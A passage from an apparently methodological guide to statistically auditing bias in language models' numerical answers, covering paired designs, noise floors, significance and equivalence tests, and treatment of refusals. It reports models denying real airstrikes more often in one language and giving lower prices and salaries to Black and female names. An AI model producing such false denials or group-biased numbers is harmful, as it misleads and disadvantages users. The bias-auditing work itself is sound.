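The researcher also has to keep the pairs intact when analysing only part of the data. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. They reworded the instructions for some of the job applications, but the Black and White names in that subset belonged to different applications. As a result, the new wording seemed to bias the models against applicants with Black names, with a raw difference of −0.32 rating points. On applications shared by both groups of names, the effect of the wording was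 about −0.01.

Some services also let researchers pair answers by random seed, so that the software uses the same random numbers for both prompts. If the two prompts lead to similar token probabilities, the software will often draw the same tokens, and part of the random variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. If the paired answers have a correlation of r around their respective averages, the second term of the formula becomes 2W²(1 − r)/(Nn). With one answer per question and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 0.141 to 0.122. With 50 repeats, pairing by seed barely reduces the standard error, because averaging has already removed almost all the resampling noise.

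Young and Matthews checked whether using the same seed for both versions of a prompt helped in their audit. Changing the patient's race or sex altered the answer a median of 0.89 times as often with the same seed as with different seeds. Using the same seed didn't help for 11 of the 22 model configurations that accepted one, including all those that reasoned at length before answering, perhaps because a single different token early in a long text changes everything after it.

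### Differences, ratios or logarithms

An average of plain differences depends mostly on the deadliest airstrikes, so ratios are usually better for death tolls or the prices of very different products. Plain differences work well for ratings on a fixed scale, or for questions whose answers are of similar size, such as salaries for one kind of job.

Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, which the researcher can then average. An average log gap of 0.34 means the toll is typically e^0.34, or 1.4, times as high in one language as in the other. For moderate gaps, the symmetric percentage difference from the airstrike study gives almost the same number, but extreme cases affect an average of logarithms more. If the two averages are 30 and 1, the log gap is 3.4, while the symmetric difference is 1.87.

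The measured gap between two versions of a prompt can depend on whether the researcher averages the answers before or after taking logarithms. Suppose a model answers 10 and 40 equally often in Arabic and always 20 in Hebrew. The average answers are 25 and 20, and the difference between their logarithms is 0.22. But the average logarithm is the same in both languages, so a researcher who takes logarithms first finds no gap.

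### Means or medians

Medians are even less sensitive to unusual answers. Suppose the model gives the ten answers from the first section in Arabic (10, 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30 and 51), and the same ten in Hebrew except with a 15 in place of the 51. The mean is 20 in Arabic and 16.4 in Hebrew, but the median is 15 in both.

That is an advantage if the 51 is a copying error. But if GPT-3.5 mistook airstrikes for more famous ones more often when asked in Arabic, as Steinert and Kazenwadel suspect, the rare high answers are the bias, and the median hides it. The researcher should choose the main measure before seeing the answers, and can report the other too.

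The choice between mean and median also arises when combining questions. A few airstrikes with very large gaps can shift the mean gap, while the median gap describes a typical airstrike. The variance formula applies only to the mean.

### Which test to use

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the condition had no effect. A sign-flip permutation test calculates this from the gaps. Suppose six airstrikes have log gaps of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, with an average of 0.4. If the language has no systematic effect, each gap could just as easily have had the opposite sign. There are 2⁶, or 64, ways to assign the signs, and four of them give an average at least 0.4 from zero, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06.

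If all six gaps had been positive, the p-value would have been 2/64, or 0.03, the lowest possible for six questions. Asking each question 5,000 times instead of five would not lower this limit. Young and Matthews faced the same limit with six patient cases. No result could have remained significant after a correction for seven comparisons, so they relied mainly on 50 other cases.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use another permutation test to compare the answers to a single pair of prompts. They pool the answers, repeatedly divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original ones. This tests whether changing the prompt affects the answers to that question. Shuffling the answers about 50 airstrikes in the same way still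 can't show whether a gap applies to airstrikes in general, because it reproduces only the variation from asking the same question repeatedly.

A clustered bootstrap estimates a confidence interval. The researcher draws 50 airstrikes at random, with replacement, from the original 50, so some appear several times and others not at all. For each airstrike drawn, the researcher includes all its answers in both languages, then calculates the average gap across the sample. Repeating this procedure, say, 10,000 times gives a range of average gaps, and the middle 95% form the interval. Drawing individual answers instead of whole airstrikes would again give the standard error of 0.014. The method is unreliable with very few questions, and Young and Matthews call their intervals from six cases approximate.

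A mixed-effects model estimates the average gap and the sources of variation together. For airstrike i, it can take the form

y = μ + βc + uᵢ + vᵢc + ε

Here y is the logarithm of one answer, and c is 0 for Hebrew and 1 for Arabic. The average level in Hebrew is μ, and the average gap between the languages is β. For airstrike i, uᵢ is the difference between its level in Hebrew and μ, and vᵢ is the difference between its gap and β. The standard deviation of vᵢ is S, and the standard deviation of the remaining noise, ε, is W. A researcher who leaves out vᵢ assumes that the gap is the same for every airstrike. In the example, this assumption shrinks the standard error from 0.10 to about 0.017.

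All three methods should lead to similar conclusions if every question has the same number of answers, unless there are very few questions. The sign-flip test is the simplest. Mixed models are useful when some questions have fewer answers than others, or when several things vary at once. Vohra and Ravikiran's model, for example, has separate terms for the application and the pair of names. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired and clustered comparisons.

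### Comparing whole distributions

Two prompts can produce very different answers with the same average. Suppose a model always answers 20 in Hebrew, while in Arabic it answers 10 half the time and 30 half the time. Both averages are 20, so a test that compares averages would detect no difference, even though a user who asks in Arabic never gets 20.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two languages in the share of answers at or below any given number. At 10 deaths, the share is 0 in Hebrew and 0.5 in Arabic, and no other number gives a larger difference, so the statistic is 0.5. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the answers in one language would have to move to match those in the other. Here every answer of 20 must move by 10, so the distance is 10 deaths.

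The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic ignores how far apart the answers are. If the model always estimates 20 deaths when asked in Hebrew and 21 when asked in Arabic, the statistic is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is one death, and it is usually the more informative measure for death tolls. Standard tables for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assume that no two answers are identical, but language models usually repeat some answers, so a permutation test is a better way to calculate the p-value.

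Neither measure shows which language has the higher tolls. Both are also usually above zero even when the two batches of answers come from the same prompt. To account for this, the researcher can take the distance between Hebrew and Arabic for each airstrike, subtract the distance between two separate Hebrew batches, and test whether the 50 differences are above zero on average. For most audits, the average gap is still the better main result because a claim of bias normally has a direction.

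### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how much answers differ when a researcher reruns the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for medical decisions. A model made six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, such as whether to move the patient to intensive care. The researchers ran the same prompts ten times, and the decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons between two runs, or 8.7%.

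The rate was 2.2% for intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the developer nor the disclosed size of a model explained the differences. Auditors therefore have to measure the noise floor for their own model, questions and settings.

A small pilot shows how easily noise can look like bias. When the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, but 5 of 24 also changed when they left the description unchanged.

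A rate of change no higher than the noise floor doesn't prove that a model is fair. If a model answers yes to a prompt with probability p, two runs of that prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the noise floor. Suppose changing the patient description raises the probability of a yes from 0.3 to 0.4. The noise floors for the two descriptions are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. Two runs with different descriptions disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46. A shift of ten percentage points puts the rate of disagreement only one point above the average noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this difference is always the square of the change in probability.

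Numerical answers behave similarly. If repeated answers have the same standard deviation, W, in both conditions, the average squared difference between two single answers is 2W² plus the square of the gap between the conditions' averages. With W = 0.5, a gap of 0.1 raises it only from 0.50 to 0.51. Averaging the signed differences works better because the random differences cancel while the gap remains. For yes-or-no decisions, Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend counting how many of the changed decisions went in each direction.

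To find the noise floor for the airstrike example, a researcher could ask every Hebrew question 100 times and compare the first 50 answers to each with the last 50, as if they came from two conditions. The gap for a single airstrike would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.25 / 50), or 0.1, so a gap of 0.15 between Hebrew and Arabic for one airstrike could easily be noise. The average gap over all 50 airstrikes would usually be within 0.03 of zero. A larger average gap between languages would still not justify a general claim, because rerunning a prompt reproduces only the second term of the variance formula.

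The comparison also has to treat seeds consistently. In Young and Matthews's audit, Gemma 3 12B gave different answers about a strong opioid in 17.9% of pairs when only the seed changed, and in 5.7% when only the patient's stated race or sex changed. The second rate is low because those pairs shared a seed, so it doesn't show that identity matters less than chance. When both the seed and the patient's stated race or sex changed, the rate was 19.3%, close to the 17.9% from changing the seed alone.

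### Neutral changes as a control

Running the same prompt again doesn't show how a model reacts to changes that should make no difference. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested such reactions with questions from US opinion surveys. They made some changes known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options, and others known not to, such as typing errors and swapped letters. They collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models, then tested whether the average change across questions differed from zero.

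All nine models' answers shifted significantly after some of the neutral changes. Because typing errors could also shift a model's answers, a shift after reversing the options was weak evidence that the model shared the human bias. The models were versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and newer ones may be less sensitive to typing errors.

Models are still sensitive to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical exam questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. When they compared those effects with the effects of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

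The similar rates don't rule out a gender bias, since a small shift in one direction barely affects how often answers change. Yang and colleagues found that measures based on the model's answer probabilities were much more sensitive, and that regression could also show the direction of an effect. With these methods, they found a clear gender bias, even relative to a neutral control, when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

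A second, independent translation into the same language is a suitable control for a comparison of languages. If the answers to two Arabic translations differ as much as the answers to the Hebrew and Arabic versions, the wording may explain the gap. Similarly, a second name from the same group is a control for a comparison of names. The airstrike study translated each question once per language, so it has no such control.

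### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor tests 20 languages against English and none has any effect, the auditor can still expect one significant result at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. With m comparisons, the researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. Those before it count as findings. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all findings to 5%. The researcher compares the k-th lowest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, finds the highest p-value that is not above its threshold, and counts it and all lower ones as findings. The table applies both methods to five invented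 p-values.

| p-value | Holm threshold | Passes Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | yes | 0.01 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.03 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | no | 0.04 | yes |
| 0.400 | 0.0500 | no | 0.05 | no |

Whether a difference counts as significant also depends on which comparisons the researcher corrects together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had a p-value below 0.05. Six remained significant after Holm's method was applied within groups of seven, but none did after the Benjamini–Hochberg method was applied across the whole study. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends defining these groups before collecting data and disclosing any prompts that the researcher tried and abandoned. Otherwise, a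 researcher could test ten wordings, report only the one with a significant gap, and correct as if it were the only comparison.

Comparisons that share a reference group are not independent. If the answers for White men are low by chance, every other group's answers will appear higher. Seven gaps in the same direction may then all come from one chance error in the reference group.

### How large a gap could the study detect?

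The minimum detectable effect is the true average gap that a study would find significant with a given probability, usually 80%. At the 5% significance level, it is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard error of 0.10, this is a log gap of 0.28, or estimated death tolls 32% higher in one language than in the other. The study would probably miss a gap of 10%. If the researcher made ten comparisons and tested each at the 0.5% level to limit false positives, the minimum detectable effect would rise to about 0.37, or 44%.

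Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of size δ:

N = 2.8² × (S² + 2W²/n) / δ²

For a log gap of 0.1 and 50 repeats, this is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or 392 airstrikes. With five repeats, it is 463. A small pilot can provide values for S and W, but a pilot with few questions estimates S poorly.

Researchers can also check which gaps their method would miss by adding gaps of known size to the data. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the models' rankings of patients. When the added gap was 0.50, they estimated it at 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. When it was 0.10, they estimated it at 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the analysis could not distinguish it from zero.

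### When does a null result mean no bias?

A non-significant gap can mean that the model is unbiased or that the study was too small to detect the bias. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, since a small enough test will never find a difference. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out every gap large enough to matter.

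The researcher first chooses a margin, such as a log gap of 0.10 in either direction, then uses two one-sided tests to check whether the average gap is below +0.10 and above −0.10. In practice, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely within the margin.

| Average gap | Standard error | Significantly different from zero | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of ±0.10 |
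|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | no | −0.11 to 0.21 | inconclusive |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | no | −0.04 to 0.06 | no gap large enough to matter |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | yes | 0.02 to 0.08 | a gap exists but is below the margin |
| 0.34 | 0.10 | yes | 0.18 to 0.50 | a gap larger than the margin |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the second supports the claim that the average gap is negligible. The third shows why significance alone is a poor guide in large studies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, effects far too small to matter can become significant.

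The purpose of the audit should determine the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* instead reports the narrowest margin that the data support, which would be about 0.21 for the first result in the table. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that such a margin shows only which effects the study can exclude, not that the remaining ones are harmless.

A study can also be conclusive for one outcome and not for another. Young and Matthews could rule out differences of one point or more in every comparison of pain ratings, though they consider that margin generous. But from their first six cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids.

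Even a convincing equivalence test applies only to the average. In the running example, S is 0.7, so the toll of a single airstrike would often be twice as high in one language as in the other, even if the average gap were exactly zero. The higher toll would be in Hebrew for some airstrikes and in Arabic for others. Someone who asks about one airstrike would still get a different answer depending on the language, so a report should give S as well as the average gap. The researcher can estimate S² by subtracting 2W²/n from the variance of the measured gaps.

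### Errors that more questions don't reduce

The standard error includes anything that varies from question to question. If the translation garbles the name of one village, the gap for that airstrike changes, and S reflects this. But if the translation renders "killed" in every Arabic question with a word that also covers the wounded, all the gaps shift in the same direction. Asking about 500 airstrikes instead of 50 would then give the same wrong average with a smaller standard error. This systematic error in the experiment could produce a gap even if the model's knowledge were the same in both languages.

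| Choice in the experiment | How it can create or change a gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | a term has a broader meaning in one language | independent translations, read by native speakers |
| System prompt | an instructed role affects the languages differently | repeat with another role and with none |
| Model version | the service updates the model between two conditions | fix the version and alternate the conditions |
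| Provider | the same model runs with different software or precision | fix the provider, then repeat with another |

Mixing the two versions of the prompt in random order takes little extra effort. If a researcher asks all the Hebrew questions on Monday and all the Arabic ones on Tuesday, a model update overnight could look like an effect of language. Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend recording the time of each request, because companies can change a model without changing its name.

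Accidental differences between prompts can also be mistaken for bias. In the pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model declined one request in the reference condition, so they sent it again with an added explanation that the patients were invented. Two of the apparent demographic effects came from this change. They discarded both because the prompts no longer differed only in the patient's description.

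The provider can have a large effect on a model's answers. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B on their own computer, with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each, and through a commercial service at 16 bits. The service's version recommended the higher opioid dose 23 to 25 percentage points more often, although its pain ratings were almost the same. The software and prompt format also differed, so the difference in precision may not be the cause. The differences between patient groups did not change detectably. Pairing can remove a shift like this if the shift is equal in both conditions, but the researcher has to check that it is.

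The choice of cue used to signal a user's race can reverse a result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave more favourable legal advice to Black users than to White users with some cues and less favourable advice with others. A test that uses only names can't show how the model would respond to dialect or a stated race.

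In Seryakov's poker experiment, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 appeared to change which names the model treated differently, and some effects changed direction. With ten names and two temperatures, some of these changes could be due to chance. Seryakov recommends either varying choices such as temperature and reporting the resulting uncertainty separately, or limiting the conclusion to the tested settings. For example, if three independent translations gave average log gaps of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.41, a researcher could report the range from 0.30 to 0.41 for the choice of translation alongside the standard error of 0.10 for the choice of airstrikes.

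## What should be done with refusals and replies that are not a number?

The comparisons so far require a number from every reply. But a model may refuse, say that it has no information, answer "dozens", or deny that the event happened. If it gives such replies more often under one prompt condition, the remaining numbers are not comparable across conditions.

A model might know the tolls of ten airstrikes, five famous ones with 30 deaths each and five obscure ones with 10 each. Asked in Arabic, it gives all ten tolls, and the average is 20. Asked in Hebrew, it gives the same tolls for the famous airstrikes but says it has no information about the others, so the average is 30, even though no toll differs between the languages. Comparing only the airstrikes with numbers in both languages removes this false gap, but the result then applies only to famous airstrikes. This comparison also doesn't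 help if the model refuses to give a toll for an airstrike mainly when it would have given a low number.

The distortion can be large. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Going by self-reported race, white voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters. Going by the model's labels, they were 10.3 years older. The model had left about half of the voters unlabelled. Using self-reported race for only the labelled voters still made the difference 4.4 years too large, so most of the error came from leaving out the unlabelled voters, and only 1.6 years came from wrong labels. The Black voters for whom the model answered "Unknown" were 55 on average, compared with 50 for all Black voters.

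### The evasive answers in the airstrike study

Steinert and Kazenwadel call a reply evasive if it denies the airstrike or describes a different event. They report 50 evasive replies in Hebrew versus 7 in Arabic, and 52 in Turkish versus none in Kurdish. They don't count a reply as evasive if it only lacks an exact toll, but they exclude both kinds from their averages. Replies without an exact toll were also more common in the attacker's language, though Steinert and Kazenwadel don't report how common.

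Counting these replies as zero deaths reportedly raises the gaps from about a third to more than 50%. This is hard to reconcile with how few there were, since 50 evasive replies are only 2% of the 2,500 collected per language. If they were spread evenly over the airstrikes and all other replies contained a number, counting them as zeros would raise the gap between Hebrew and Arabic from 34% to 36%.

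The 50 and 52 might instead be percentages. The zeros would then raise both gaps to about 90% or more, which would be strange to describe as "more than 50%". In their 2023 preprint, Steinert and Kazenwadel had 100 replies per language, of which 29 were evasive in Hebrew, 5 in Arabic, 38 in Turkish and none in Kurdish. Zeros would have raised those gaps to roughly 45% and 55%, close to the "more than 50 percent" that the preprint also reports, so they may have kept the phrase in the article. It is also possible that so many replies were vague that the evasive ones made up a large share of the rest. Settling this would require counting the replies in the published logs.

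### Why a denial is neither a zero nor a missing value

Denials can arguably be counted as zeros. Steinert and Kazenwadel point out that a user who reads that an airstrike never happened gets the impression that nobody died. A search engine would at least have listed the few existing reports.

But "there was no such airstrike" is a false statement about whether the event took place, not an estimate of zero deaths. A real zero would be a reply such as "The airstrike hit an empty building and killed nobody." Zeros also distort the arithmetic, because if the average is zero in one language, the study's formula gives a gap of 200% whether the average in the other language is 3 or 300. The combined figure then depends heavily on how often the model denied the attack, although it looks like a difference in death tolls.

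Treating a denial as a missing value hides it. A missing value is normally a number that exists but nobody recorded, such as the income of someone who skipped a survey question. A denial is a complete reply, and it may mislead a user more than a toll that is a third too low. The reply "I have no information about this" is closer to a missing value. It is also less harmful than a denial, because the user knows to look elsewhere.

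Zeros can also make a gap smaller. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. The researchers scored the replies for bias with seven automated tools. One of them, a language model acting as a judge, flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans when refusals were left out, and 2.03 times as often when they were included. The ratio fell because the judge rated most refusals as unbiased and more of the refusals were about North Koreans.

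Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the scores of the actual answers. They caution that their prompts about North Koreans may have triggered refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality bias. Reporting the refusal rate separately at least lets readers notice refusals that need explaining.

For the airstrikes, this would mean reporting how often the model denied the attack in each language and, separately, the typical toll when it gave one. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compares refusal rates with a chi-square test, which treats every reply as independent. When questions are repeated, the unit of analysis should be the airstrike rather than the reply, as for the gap in tolls.

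Refusals also vary from one run to the next. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a survey about abortion in the role of 627 people, three times each. It refused for 52, 64 and 55 of them in the three runs. It refused at least once for 107 people, but every time for only 17. A single run would therefore have missed about half of the 107.

### How much could the missing numbers matter?

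In an invented example, prompt condition A produces a number in 95% of replies, and those numbers average 20. Condition B produces a number in 60% of replies, and those average 15. The table shows how the difference between the two averages depends on what the researcher assumes about the replies without a number.

| Assumption about the missing numbers | Mean in A | Mean in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
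| same average as the recorded numbers | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| all zero | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 in A, 40 in B | 19 | 25 | −6 |
| 40 in A, 0 in B | 21 | 9 | 12 |

If the missing numbers in B are all counted as 0, its mean is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9. If the missing numbers could lie anywhere from 0 to 40, the gap could be anything from −6 to 12, so the researcher can't tell which condition has the higher mean. Collecting more replies doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the range of possible values multiplied by the sum of the two missing shares, here 40 × (0.05 + 0.40) = 18. If B had produced a number in 90% of replies, the gap would have been between 1.5 and 7.5, and its direction would have been clear.

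These bounds are deliberately pessimistic. It can be more informative to calculate what the missing numbers would have to be for the gap to disappear. If the missing numbers in A average 20, those in B would have to average 27.5, because 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 20. That is nearly twice the average of the numbers B produced. Whether it is plausible depends on which questions the model left unanswered.

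Choosing the limits also requires judgement. A probability must lie between 0% and 100%, but a death toll has no natural maximum, and raising the upper limit from 40 to 100 would widen the range to between −30 and 15. The bounds describe the answers the model might have given if every reply had been a number. In B, users received no number in 40% of cases, so the bounds don't describe what they actually saw.

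### Filling in missing numbers

In their audit of names, Salinas and colleagues found no usable number in 0.04% of their 168,000 replies. They replaced each of these replies with the median for the same question, race and gender. They chose not to drop them because a name may affect whether the model gives a number, so dropping them could make the groups incomparable.

Imputing the group's own median doesn't fully solve this problem, because it assumes that the missing numbers resemble the recorded ones. In the example above, replacing B's missing numbers with 15 would give the same gap of 5 as leaving them out. It would also make the result look more certain without adding any information. If B had 60 numbers with a standard deviation of 10, their standard error would be 1.3. Adding 40 copies of 15 would reduce it to 0.8.

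So few replies were missing in the study that the rule for handling them hardly matters overall. But 43 of the 62 missing numbers were for Black names and 19 for white names. Most came from one question, about what to offer for a house when the model knew only the seller's name. On that question, 31 replies for Black names and 12 for white names had no number, out of 2,000 each. The average offers differed by about $3,200. Missing offers anywhere from zero to $700,000, about twice the average, could have changed this difference by up to roughly $7,500 in either direction, so the direction of a small gap can be uncertain even when only about 1% of replies are missing.

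*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which gave models personality questionnaires, never imputes values for refused questions. It calculates a score only if at least 14 of the score's 16 questions have a valid answer, and drops the whole questionnaire if any score fails this test. In one condition, Llama refused only 37 of 1,500 questions, but this excluded 5 of 15 questionnaires.

### Turning replies into numbers

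Many replies contain a number but need a rule for recording it. The table lists suggested rules for the question of how many people an airstrike killed.

| Reply | Number to record | Category to count |
|---|---|---|
| "15 people were killed" | 15 | number |
| "reports vary, but probably about 15" | 15 | hedged number |
| "between 10 and 20" | 15, plus both ends | range |
| "at least 15" | 15, marked as a minimum | open-ended range |
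| "dozens" | none | vague |
| "which of the two airstrikes do you mean?" | none | request for clarification |
| "I can't help with that" | none | refusal |
| "there was no such airstrike" | none | denial |
| "13 soldiers died in a cave" | none | different event |

Salinas and colleagues used the midpoint for the seven replies that gave a range. Four of these had no clear limit, such as a salary "from around \$60,000 to over \$100,000". They set the upper end of that range at $109,000, reasoning that the model would have mentioned $110,000 if the range extended further. This gives a midpoint of $84,500, compared with $80,000 if the upper end is $100,000. The midpoint can be a poor summary of a wide range. For 10 to 1,000 deaths it is 505, while the middle on a logarithmic scale is 100. Midpoints also discard the uncertainty expressed by the range. If every reply is "between 10 and 20", every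 recorded number is 15 and there is no spread. Repeating the analysis with only the lower ends, and then only the upper ends, shows whether using midpoints affects the results.

An auditor should count hedges separately because they may be more common in one condition. In the data of Kashif and colleagues, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Refusals showed the reverse pattern. Requests for clarification can also be more common in one condition. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts them as "soft refusals" and finds them mostly in replies to prompts that state the user's identity. But if two airstrikes hit the same town on one day, asking which one the user means is the best reply, and an auditor shouldn't count it as a failure.

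Scripts that extract numbers from replies can record the wrong one. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, asked models what percentage of the buildings in a satellite image were damaged, and recorded the first valid number in each reply. That rule works well for questions answered with only a percentage. But if the question were how many people an airstrike killed, a reply that begins "In the airstrike on August 21, 2014" would be recorded as 21 deaths.

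Errors that affect only one condition are the most dangerous, because they can create a gap between conditions. A script that looks only for the digits 0 to 9 will miss an Arabic reply that writes 15 as ١٥. In Turkish, "1.500" normally means fifteen hundred, but software with English settings reads it as one and a half. The same problem occurs if the model switches to gallons or thousands of dollars in only one condition and the script misreads the units.

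In Kashif and colleagues' second set of prompts, Llama refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. Their first filter searched for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 refusals with a curly one. All 20 were about North Koreans, and the ratio appeared to be 1.15. Checking a random sample of replies by hand in every condition can catch such errors. If the replies have been translated into one language, the person checking them doesn't need to know which condition they came from.

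### The cost of forcing a number

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by writing prompts that nearly always produce a number. Steinert and Kazenwadel chose their question wording and the expert role for this reason. With an ordinary instruction, replies gave an exact toll more often in one language than in the other. This difference would have affected users, and the expert role probably concealed part of it.

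Salinas and colleagues instruct the model to reply only with a number and to give its best guess. For elections with two candidates, they also forbid 50, the obvious answer when the prompt gives only a name. This may reveal a preference that would not otherwise appear in the replies, or it may produce an arbitrary number.

Forcing a model to answer can also make its answers less accurate. Pipal and colleagues tried four wordings on 200 names per task, and every wording that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy among the names the model labelled. Letting models abstain has a drawback too. When Chen and colleagues allowed the answer "unsure", place names caused fewer false reports of damage, but the models detected 20 percentage points less of the real damage.

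Whether forcing the model to give a number reflects ordinary use depends on who is asking. A company's software may well need a bare salary figure that it can pass on without anyone reading it, and the prompts of Salinas and colleagues are realistic for that use. Someone who asks a chatbot about an airstrike usually accepts a few sentences, which may include a range, a warning or an admission that the model doesn't know. The difference between forced and free replies probably matters more for later models. In a small test, Steinert and Kazenwadel found that GPT-4 gave fewer denials and fewer exact tolls than GPT-3.5, though denials were still more common in Hebrew and Turkish.

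An auditor can ask each question in a plain version and in a version that forces a numerical answer. The plain version shows how often users in each condition receive a number, a denial or a refusal, and the forced version shows which numbers the model produces when it must give one. If a gap between conditions appears only in the forced version, and mainly for questions the model otherwise declines to answer, it reflects how the model guesses and is weak evidence of what most users will read.

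## What biases have numerical audits found?

Audits of model-generated prices and salaries have mostly found lower numbers for women, and often for people with Black names. Recent audits of pain care, and of decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients, found no reliable differences. Nearly all of these audits required the model to give a number or choose from a fixed list, so they show how a model answers when it can't hedge.

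### Names, prices and elections

The audit by Salinas and colleagues, released in 2024 and revised in January 2025, became a reference point for later audits. They wrote 14 questions about a named person, such as how much to offer for a bicycle the person is selling, or how likely the person is to win a seat on Chicago's city council. Each question had three versions. The first gave little more than the name, the second added a description, and the third also added a number, such as the bicycle's value in a price guide. They used 40 names, with ten first names for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender, and chose first names that Americans in surveys strongly associated with that race. The table shows average answers from GPT-4, the main model.

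| Question | Information given | Black names | White names | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offer for a bicycle | name only | $74 | $154 | $156 | $71 |
| | description | $338 | $342 | $345 | $334 |
| | description and value | $394 | $394 | $395 | $393 |
| First offer for a house | name only | $351,640 | $348,488 | $372,145 | $327,982 |
| | description | $275,710 | $302,528 | $283,536 | $294,703 |
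| | description and value | $449,412 | $449,675 | $449,562 | $449,525 |
| Salary offer to a lawyer | name only | $81,662 | $81,135 | $83,218 | $79,580 |
| | experience | $67,228 | $69,338 | $70,900 | $65,665 |
| | experience and previous salary | $129,462 | $129,122 | $128,990 | $129,595 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | name only | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| | CV | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |
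| | CV and campaign funds | 45% | 52% | 48% | 49% |

When the bicycle question gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested offering an average of $226 to sellers with names associated with white men and $61 to sellers with names associated with Black women. The seller's name was the only clue to the bicycle's value.

Most, but not all, of the gaps disadvantaged women or people with Black names. When the researchers asked how new professional basketball players would rank, a question they designed to bring out the opposite stereotype, GPT-4 ranked players with Black names higher. It also suggested offering software developers with Black names about $1,300 more than those with white names when the prompt included no other information about them.

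Describing the item didn't reliably reduce the gap. A description almost eliminated it for the bicycle, but created a gap of nearly $27,000 between Black and white sellers of the same house. Some of GPT-4's replies included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

Adding a number to the prompt removed most of the gaps, though sometimes only because the model based its answer entirely on that number. When the sports prompt included a range of 40th to 50th for similar players' rankings, GPT-4 ranked every player 45th, whatever their name. Young and Matthews saw the same behaviour in a pilot for their audit of pain care. When the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of four models repeated it every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of replies. They removed the patient's rating from the main experiments because a copied number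 can't show bias.

Including a number in the question can also create a gap. In the city council question, stating how much money the candidate had raised increased the race gap from zero to seven percentage points. Unlike a price guide's valuation, campaign funds don't translate directly into the answer, so the model still had to interpret them. But for mayoral and Senate candidates, the race gap with funds included was one point or less.

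### How reliable are the results for names?

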